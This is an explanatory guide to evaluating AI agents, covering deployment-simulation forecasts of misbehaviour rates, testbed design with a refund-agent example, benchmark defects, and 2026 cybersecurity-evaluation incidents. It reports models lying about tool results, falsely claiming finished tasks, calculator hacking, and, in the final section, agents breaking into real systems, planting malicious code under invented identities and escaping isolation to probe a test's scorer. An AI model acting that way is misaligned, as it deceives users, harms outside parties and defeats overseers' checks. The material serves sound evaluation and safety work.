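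The two rates can differ because the conversations differ or because the simulation doesn't behave like the product. The same grader produces both rates, so comparing them reveals little about its mistakes. If it misses half of the model's lies both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though the true rate is twice the forecast. Step 5 therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict its graders' verdicts, and the graders need separate checks.

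These are also rates per response. The support agent averages 2.9 replies per conversation, so the owner's limit of 1 wrongful refund in 10,000 conversations corresponds to about 1 in 29,000 replies.

Regenerating a single response doesn't remove the old model's influence, because the old model also wrote the earlier replies. If the old support agent promised a refund that policy doesn't allow, the new agent has to deal with a promise it might never have made. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, but less so for refund fraud, where the customer changes tactics in response to the agent.

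### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

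They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of OpenAI evaluations made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. That set covers only nine of the kinds of harmful content.

Over the three releases, 13 of the rates covered by Challenging Prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed involved extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the difficult prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change at each release. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. Over all 27 changes, large and small,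 the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16. The simulation was better, but the gap between 92% and 54% probably overstates its advantage on other failures.

Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so an evaluator also needs to know whether to believe a forecast of a large change. In 12 of the same 27 cases, the simulation predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of those 12. The simulation was less reliable at predicting the size of the change. It predicted that unsafe responses about self-harm would fall by more than four-fifths with GPT-5.2, but they fell by only about a tenth.

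According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and realised rates on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

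The simulation had no overall advantage over reusing the previous rates. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though reusing the previous rates is bound to do badly on failures selected because their rates changed. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

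| Failure | GPT-5.2, realised | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lies about tools, such as inventing the result of a search, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who assumed the rate would stay the same would have had no warning of the increase. The simulation's forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much better guess.

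To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast p against the K failures that occurred in N responses:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score is better, because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. Common failures affect the average most. The simulation's large gain on lies about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and most of its remaining deficit against the previous rates came from one bad forecast, for calculator hacking. That leaves room for improvement, but a developer who relies on the forecasts cannot know in advance which one will be badly wrong.

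### New kinds of failure

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They say that their automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release, although they ran this check afterwards.

The search found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses. This assumes that the search never misses a failure that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for that is a single, fairly common failure. OpenAI also cautions that its simulations can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

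### Revisions to the forecasts

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed them publicly in advance. According to the paper, the researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but after the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

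They then found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. They had calculated the Challenging Prompts estimates wrongly and entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Closer than previous rates | p | Closer than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, real rates unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
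| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable on the average score if the simulation were no better than the other method. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the forecasts from before the release don't beat either method. The final version narrowly beats Challenging Prompts, but the researchers say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the last corrections after seeing the real rates.

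The researchers were right to correct the mistakes and deserve credit for publishing all three versions, but they made the April forecasts with a simulation they had improved after GPT-5.4 was already in use. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only the kind of forecast the researchers filed in March.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The conversations and the model then match real use, so any remaining difference comes from the simulated environment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

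$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel out, so if the old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. The result is encouraging for the method because a developer can fix its own software but can't know what users will ask next month. The paper doesn't include a later ChatGPT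 forecast that would show how much the fix helped.

A developer can look for this kind of error before release by replaying the old model's conversations to that same model. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 harassing responses per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But this correction doesn't reliably help. Of the nine kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts covers, it would have clearly improved the forecasts for four and worsened those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

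The forecast also depends on which conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, but later found that failure rates often varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next. They now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts, but they can't be sure because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. For the support company, last week's conversations would reflect a new product or a postal strike, while a full year's would cover the holidays.

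### Simulating tools for coding agents

An agent that uses tools is harder to replay, because one response can involve hundreds of tool calls. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The alternative is a tool simulator, which answers the agent's tool calls in place of the real service. Williams and colleagues built one from a language model and tested it on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

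A language model that simply invents the results of tool calls isn't convincing, so they gave the simulator four sources of information:

- The original run, so that an identical tool call gets an identical result. This also reproduces breakdowns such as a service that was briefly unavailable, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator can actually run commands.
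- A searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Access to network services that lets it read information but not change anything.

In a test of realism, another model was given the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four sources, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

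That result shows that one judge, based on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the difference. The researchers had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge, although they also strengthened the judge during that time. A continuation that looks realistic can still make misbehaviour more or less likely than a real one would. OpenAI got better evidence by replaying GPT-5.4's tasks to GPT-5.4, and says the resulting failure rates were "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more often in most categories, but neither the paper nor the announcement compares that forecast with what happened after GPT-5.5 came into use.

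The support company could build a similar simulator from its logged order searches, a copy of its order database from the day of each conversation, and a stand-in payment service that records attempted refunds without issuing them. The simulator needs the order records from that day, as the graders do, because a missing parcel may have turned up since.

### Replaying public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't sample its logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, could replace them. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a failure gave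 the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years old. An outsider could use it to tell roughly which failures are common and which are rare. But 64% accuracy in identifying the better model is too low to support a decision about any single failure.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a related analysis with five OpenAI models and found an area where the errors were much larger. Six of their 19 categories cover behaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. The errors in those six were about 37 times as large as in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report for all the misalignment categories, including these six. They probably averaged the errors in different ways, with a few very large errors dominating the higher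 figure. A separate score that allows for small counts also shows significantly worse results in the agentic categories, so the weakness is real, though the figure of 37 may not reflect its size accurately. WildChat's short chats contain few situations in which an agent could misreport its work.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. It roughly tripled the average error for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

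Anyone can also replay public conversations to models from several companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, ranked the models in almost the same order, but it is also an OpenAI model and may share the bias. They had compared results with real use at OpenAI, but could not do so for the other three companies.

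### Who is missing from the data, and who ran the test

The ChatGPT study covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. If the support agent ran on the API, the data would include none of its conversations. Forecasts that are accurate for ChatGPT could therefore be of little use for refund requests, which often include a photograph.

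The researchers invented the method, work for the company whose models they assessed, and used that company's models as graders. OpenAI says it has already used the method's results in deciding whether to release models. The paper's unfavourable findings make it more credible, but nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the rates from the private conversations. There appears to be no independent replication yet. Another developer could provide one by publishing forecasts before a release, leaving the simulation unchanged until the real rates are known, and having an outside auditor do the scoring.

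## Designing tasks and building testbeds

Replays and samples only cover requests that customers have already made. To test the support agent on anything else, the company has to write the tasks itself. Besides skilled fraud, the company might want to test what happens when the payment service fails halfway through a refund, which is too rare to sample. And if next month's version will be able to cancel orders, the company can't learn from existing logs how the agent will use that ability.

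Designing tasks also lets an evaluator change one thing while keeping everything else the same, which is the best way to find out why an agent fails.

### A factorial test of the support agent

Suppose the agent sometimes grants refunds that policy doesn't allow. It may be more lenient about small amounts, give in to insistent customers, or misread unclear rules. To find out why, an evaluator writes 200 stories about invalid refund requests and makes eight versions of each, one for every combination of two amounts, two levels of pressure and two wordings of the rule. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Both wordings forbid the refund, but one does so plainly and the other requires the agent to combine two clauses. The table gives invented results for the 1,600 conversations, as the share of requests that the agent granted.

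| Rule | Customer | $40 refund | $400 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Calm | 2% | 1% |
| Clear | Insistent | 4% | 3% |
| Unclear | Calm | 10% | 9% |
| Unclear | Insistent | 32% | 31% |

The amount makes almost no difference. Insistence raises the average rate from 5.5% to 17.5%, adding 2 percentage points when the rule is clear and 22 when it is unclear. The company should therefore rewrite its unclear rules before it tries to train the agent to resist pressure.

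Each comparison uses all 1,600 conversations, so the effect of pressure has a margin of error of about three points if the conversations are independent. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 4,800 conversations, and they wouldn't show that pressure matters mainly when the rule is unclear.

The company could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its log. Suppose that 80% of customers with invalid $400 claims are insistent, compared with 20% of those with invalid $40 claims, and that half of each group's claims fall under unclear rules. The log would show the agent granting 14.6% of the large claims and 8.4% of the small ones. Large amounts would seem to make the agent careless, although it is slightly stricter about them.

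An analyst could try to correct for this by comparing calm customers only with each other. But the company receives about 200 invalid requests a month. If half are for $400, only about ten of those will come from calm customers and fall under an unclear rule. Customers may also become insistent because the agent refused them, which would make pressure partly a result of the agent's behaviour. And insistent customers may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as being better liars.

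### Defining the property and ruling out other explanations

The first step in designing a test is to define the construct precisely, because a construct, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). For example, "following the refund policy" is a construct. A usable definition might be that the agent pays a refund if and only if the written policy allows it, given the order record and the customer's evidence. This definition leaves out politeness and speed, which need their own tests.

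Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion, which is what counts as a good response, with the metric used to score it. Here the criterion is a correct refund decision, and the metric might be the share of conversations that end with the expected entry in the payment log. An agent could produce the expected entry by luck, for example by paying the right sum only because the customer happened to name it.

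The evaluator should then list other reasons why the agent might pass or fail, and add a check for each.

| Result | Another possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses an invalid request | It refuses every request | Add a valid request that differs in one detail |
| The agent refuses an invalid request | It never found the order | Look for the order search in the tool log |
| The agent refuses an invalid request | It used common sense and ignored the policy | Remove the policy and run the task again |
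| The agent grants an invalid request | The rule has two reasonable readings | Have two policy experts decide independently |
| The agent grants an invalid request | The simulated customer misstated a fact | Compare the conversation with the script |

In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) removed the written policy to see how much the agents relied on it. On retail tasks, the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its passes therefore didn't depend on reading the policy, so the retail score is weak evidence that it can follow written rules. On airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, the same agent's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A GPT-3.5 agent's airline score fell only slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it made little use of the policy when it had one.

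A model can also fail a task because it lacks a skill the task isn't meant to test. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is meant to test reasoning, but a model that reasons correctly can still make an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates. They also point out that about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

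### Building and checking the test

Once the evaluator has chosen the factors, the next step is to write the cases. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends listing all the categories and variations, then choosing cases from each, starting with a small sample to find problems early. A language model can expand a good initial set, but the guide advises checking the results with experts and comparing them with real user logs. Without these checks, the support agent might be tested on hundreds of cases in which every fraudster writes in the same polite, complete sentences.

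The test environment should resemble the product. The guide recommends that evaluators reach the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but keep it isolated from live services. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluators should clear all traces of one task before starting the next, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freeze the environment so that later results are comparable.

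Next, a person or a program should complete every task using only the tools and information that the agent will have, because we learn nothing about the agent when it fails a task that can't be completed. The task should also require the steps it is meant to test. For example, to refuse a false claim about a missing parcel, the agent should have to look up the order, find the delivery record and apply the rule. If it can pass without opening the order, the task doesn't test those steps.

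Designers should also test the grader on answers whose correct verdicts are already known. For refunds, these should include a correct refusal in unusual words, a wrongful payment, an empty reply, and a reply that claims to have issued a refund when it hasn't. Even if the grader rejects all of 30 different bad answers, by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 10% of bad answers of that kind.

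Finally, a pilot run can expose faults that everyone missed. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at outliers, because a task that strong agents always fail may be impossible, and one that weak agents always pass may have a shortcut. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and examined the tasks with zero or low success. They also read all 40 failures from one run of the GPT-4o agent and found that typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions had caused four of them. Passing those four would have raised the agent's score from 65.2% to 68.7%.

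Piloting can introduce its own bias. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the instructions by watching one model, so the final tasks may suit that model better than others.

### Four types of testbed

| Testbed | What the evaluator supplies | What the evaluator scores | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical course | Obstacles built to fixed dimensions | Completed runs and time | Staff, space and wear on the machine |
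| Simulated workplace | Software, records, rules and simulated people | The final state of the records, and sometimes the steps taken | Careful construction, then a fee for each run |
| Procedurally generated environment | A program that creates tasks and their answers | Success on new tasks, often by difficulty | Writing and checking the program |
| Model-written audit | A description of a situation or behaviour | A judge model's ratings of the transcripts | Model fees and people to read the transcripts |

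### Physical courses

NIST's standard test methods for emergency-response robots, developed with the standards organisation ASTM International, show how to make a physical test repeatable. Testers build ramps, stairs or fields of uneven wooden blocks to published dimensions. An operator drives the robot by remote control from where they can't see or hear it directly, as they would in a real emergency. The testers count how many times the robot completes the course and measure how long it takes.

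Each course tests one skill, so a failure on the stairs points to a problem with climbing stairs, whereas a failed search of a collapsed building could have many causes. The courses also use real friction and gravity, which a simulator might model incorrectly. But the results depend partly on the operator's skill, so a good robot can score poorly with a bad driver.

The materials for a physical course are cheap, but each run takes time. Ten crossings without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot succeeds at least 74% of the time. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence would take about 300 crossings without a failure. A physical course is therefore better for comparing robots' abilities than for showing that failures are rare.

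### Simulated workplaces

The retail part of τ-bench simulates the support company, with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools. In each of its 115 tasks, a language model plays a customer with private instructions about what to request and prefer. The instructions are designed so that the policy allows only one final state of the database. The agent passes if it leaves the database in that state and tells the customer everything they needed to know.

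This scoring is fast and leaves little room for opinion, but it can't detect every mistake. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. A grader that looks at the agent's steps can catch such failures. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, whose judge inspects files, screenshots, logs and records of the agent's actions.

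Because a simulated customer can make the same request many times, τ-bench can also measure consistency. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it would pass k attempts in a row is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the average is over tasks. The GPT-4o agent passed about 61% of single attempts, but its chance of passing all of eight attempts was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been only about 2%. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which an average success rate doesn't show.

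In 2024, one attempt at a retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, or about $70 for one attempt at each of the 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues report around $200, which is closer to the cost of three attempts at each. The larger expense was writing tasks with only one correct outcome.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on longer desktop computer tasks that require them to use several applications and keep track of earlier steps. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which used the test to evaluate an agent, describes the setup as a virtual machine with imitation websites and a simulated user who can supply information or permission. The scores include both complete success and partial progress. Partial scores help distinguish an agent that fails at the last step of a long task from one that fails at the first.

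*LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model for the agent, the simulated user and the model-based part of the grading. This is convenient but weakens the result, because the agent may respond unusually well to messages written in its own style. Carro and colleagues also advise against using a grader from the same family as the tested model.

### Simulated customers and real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated customers are a good substitute for people. When only the model playing the customer changed, the same GPT-4o agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluator who compares two agents using different simulated customers could therefore mistake the customer's effect on the score for an improvement in the agent.

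The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to act as customers in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five attempts, from zero to five, the agent had passed with a simulated customer. This choice set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

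The averages are close, but the errors are larger at individual levels of difficulty. On the tasks that the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Luck could explain part of this difference, because an agent with some chance of passing can still fail five times in a row. On the tasks it had passed three times out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people, which is harder to attribute to luck. There were only three tasks at each level, though, so these figures may reflect those particular tasks more than difficulty in general.

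The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A test with one simulated customer would miss this difference. The support company could use simulated customers to find faults cheaply and then repeat some of the tasks with a varied group of people.

### Procedurally generated tasks

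Burden and colleagues define procedural generation as creating new tasks at test time from a predefined distribution. For the support agent, a program could randomly choose a product, delivery date, refund reason and customer history, then calculate whether the policy allows the refund. The company could make thousands of tasks this way and control how hard they are, for example by increasing the number of rules that apply.

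New tasks make memorisation less useful. OpenAI's Procgen Benchmark, released in 2019, consists of 16 simple video games with levels generated by a program. Agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, so testing them only on the training levels would have overstated their skill.

A more recent example is τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In its telephone-support tasks, a program combines small faults, such as a phone left in flight mode, into larger problems. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools in these tasks, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair. The benchmark uses a fixed set of 114 such tasks, which makes results comparable but protects less against memorisation than fresh tasks would.

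The main danger is an error in the program that generates the tasks. If the program applies the company's 30-day return limit incorrectly, it will give thousands of tasks the same wrong answer, and a correct agent will appear to fail consistently. People should therefore work out the answers to a random sample of tasks without seeing the program's answers.

### Scenarios written by models

Anthropic released two open-source tools in late 2025 that use language models to write and run test scenarios. The first, Petri, explores many kinds of behaviour. The evaluator writes a short instruction, for example to pose as a customer making a false claim and see whether the agent invents a policy to avoid an argument. An auditor model plays the customer, makes up the results of any tools the agent uses, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model rates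 the transcripts for qualities such as deception and sycophancy.

Anthropic first used Petri to test 14 models with 111 instructions. In some scenarios, a model working inside an invented organisation discovered apparent wrongdoing and could report it. Some models reported even harmless acts presented as wrongdoing, such as releasing clean water into the sea. Varying the seriousness of the act while keeping the rest of the scenario similar showed that these models were responding partly to the style of the story rather than to any real harm.

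Bloom, the second tool, measures one behaviour in many scenarios. The evaluator describes the behaviour and can supply examples. Bloom analyses the description, generates scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, runs them with a simulated user and simulated tools, and uses a judge model to score the results. Its main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

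The elicitation rate is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it does not measure how often they fail in real use, because Bloom designs the scenarios to provoke the behaviour. A different description or a more persistent simulated user could change the rate considerably. The models may also recognise that a scenario is artificial.

Both tools greatly reduce the work of writing and acting out scenarios. The evaluator still pays for the auditor, the tested model and the judge, and the cost per turn rises as the conversation gets longer because the models process all the earlier turns. People also need to read a selection of transcripts, including some with low scores.

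### Defects in published benchmarks

Many published benchmarks would fail the checks described above. Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in the tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible problems, and seven had flaws in how they judged success. The table lists five of these benchmarks and describes one defect in each.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on scores |
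|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks only require the agent to change nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Agents can reach the test files | A score of 100% is possible without doing the work |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests use too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | Up to 5.2 points too high |
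| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

The ten benchmarks aren't a random sample, and their makers may have fixed some of these problems since 2025. Some of the figures also describe what an agent could do rather than what agents did. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing the work, but this doesn't show that any published score was inflated. The 38% on τ-bench is more troubling, because it exceeds the roughly 35% that the GPT-4o agent scored by attempting the tasks. OSWorld's problem is easier to avoid. OSWorld 2.0 uses imitation websites, which change only when its makers change them.

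A testbed can include tasks that an agent should refuse, but it also needs matching tasks that the agent should complete. The support company could pair each invalid refund request with a nearly identical valid one and give credit only when the agent decides both correctly. An agent that does nothing or grants every request would then score zero.

Expert authors also make mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the June update, which followed a human review, addressed errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

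Such errors matter most when models become good. If a third of the answers in a test are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 67%, while a model that can solve only 5% of the problems will lose very little. Errors can therefore go unnoticed while scores are low. The AI-assisted review also suggests a remedy, in which strong models look for mistakes and experts decide which reports are right.

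A benchmark with correct answers can still measure the wrong thing. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined the property they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, but even a sizeable error would leave many benchmarks without evidence of validity.

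In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks should rank models similarly if they measure the same property (convergent validity) and less similarly if they measure different properties (discriminant validity). Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same property often ranked models quite differently. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability.

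BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy scores ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do, perhaps because a model has to read carefully to answer correctly. A good score may therefore mainly show that the model is capable, yet Desai and colleagues say BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

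The ability benchmarks are harder to interpret. The models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to do better at almost everything, so knowledge and reasoning could be distinct properties and still produce similar rankings. The low agreement between safety benchmarks could mean that they measure different but legitimate aspects of safety. Whether or not they do, a buyer shouldn't assume that a benchmark called "safety" covers the kind of safety they need.

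### From a precise result to real use

Designed tasks can measure a property more accurately than real ones, but only if the evaluator has ruled out other explanations for the result and checked the answers. Even then, the result doesn't show how often the property matters.

The factorial test illustrates this. Suppose that unclear rules and insistent customers occur independently and that the two refund amounts are equally common. If 10% of the company's 200 invalid requests a month fall under unclear rules and 20% come from insistent customers, the agent will grant about 3.1% of the invalid requests, or about six a month, which is within the owner's limit of 20. If 50% fall under unclear rules and 80% come from insistent customers, the same agent will grant about 15.1%, or about 30 a month, which is above the limit.

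The test results are the same in both cases, and running another 10,000 designed conversations wouldn't show which case applies. The company can find out by having reviewers label a random sample of real invalid requests. The designed test is still useful because it shows what to fix. If every rule were clear, the second company's wrongful refunds would fall from 30 a month to about six, even if its customers stayed as insistent.

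## Keeping a test from harming real people and systems

The factorial test of the support agent is safe when a stand-in replaces the payment service. If someone left the refund tool connected to the live service, the agent would pay out about $39,000 over the same 1,600 conversations, in 96 wrongful refunds of $40 and 88 of $400.

Evaluators still have a reason to want live connections. The real payment service sometimes times out or returns an error that nobody built into the stand-in, and an agent that works with the stand-in may not handle these failures. But a live connection also lets the agent's mistakes affect people outside the test.

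Sometimes a test affects real people by accident. Suppose an engineer copies the order system for a test and forgets that the copied records contain real email addresses. The evaluator has invented every request, but the agent emails real customers about refunds they never asked for. The designed task has in effect become a test in real operation, because real people bear the consequences. Since nobody planned it that way, nobody obtained consent, started with a small first stage or set a stopping rule.

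### Three cybersecurity evaluations in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents had acted against real people or systems during tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, the evaluator hides a piece of data on a target machine and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators commonly switch off the filters that released products use to block hacking requests, because they want to know what the model can do. Without these filters, safety depends heavily on the test environment.

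Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers one of its own evaluations in its *Incident Report*. METR examines OpenAI's case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

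| Evaluator | Internet access | Scale | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open by mistake, although the prompt ruled it out | 6 of 141,006 runs, in three incidents | Verify isolation before every evaluation |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Reconsider old permissions as models improve |
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of an isolated environment | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Isolate agents from each other too |

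Anthropic's mistake came from a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In four of the six runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real one, and the agents broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, the model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

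AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

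OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but they shared a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Anthropic's figures come to about 1 run in 23,500 and AISI's to 1 in 12, but they can't be compared as failure rates. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, while AISI counted the runs of a single evaluation with open internet access. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

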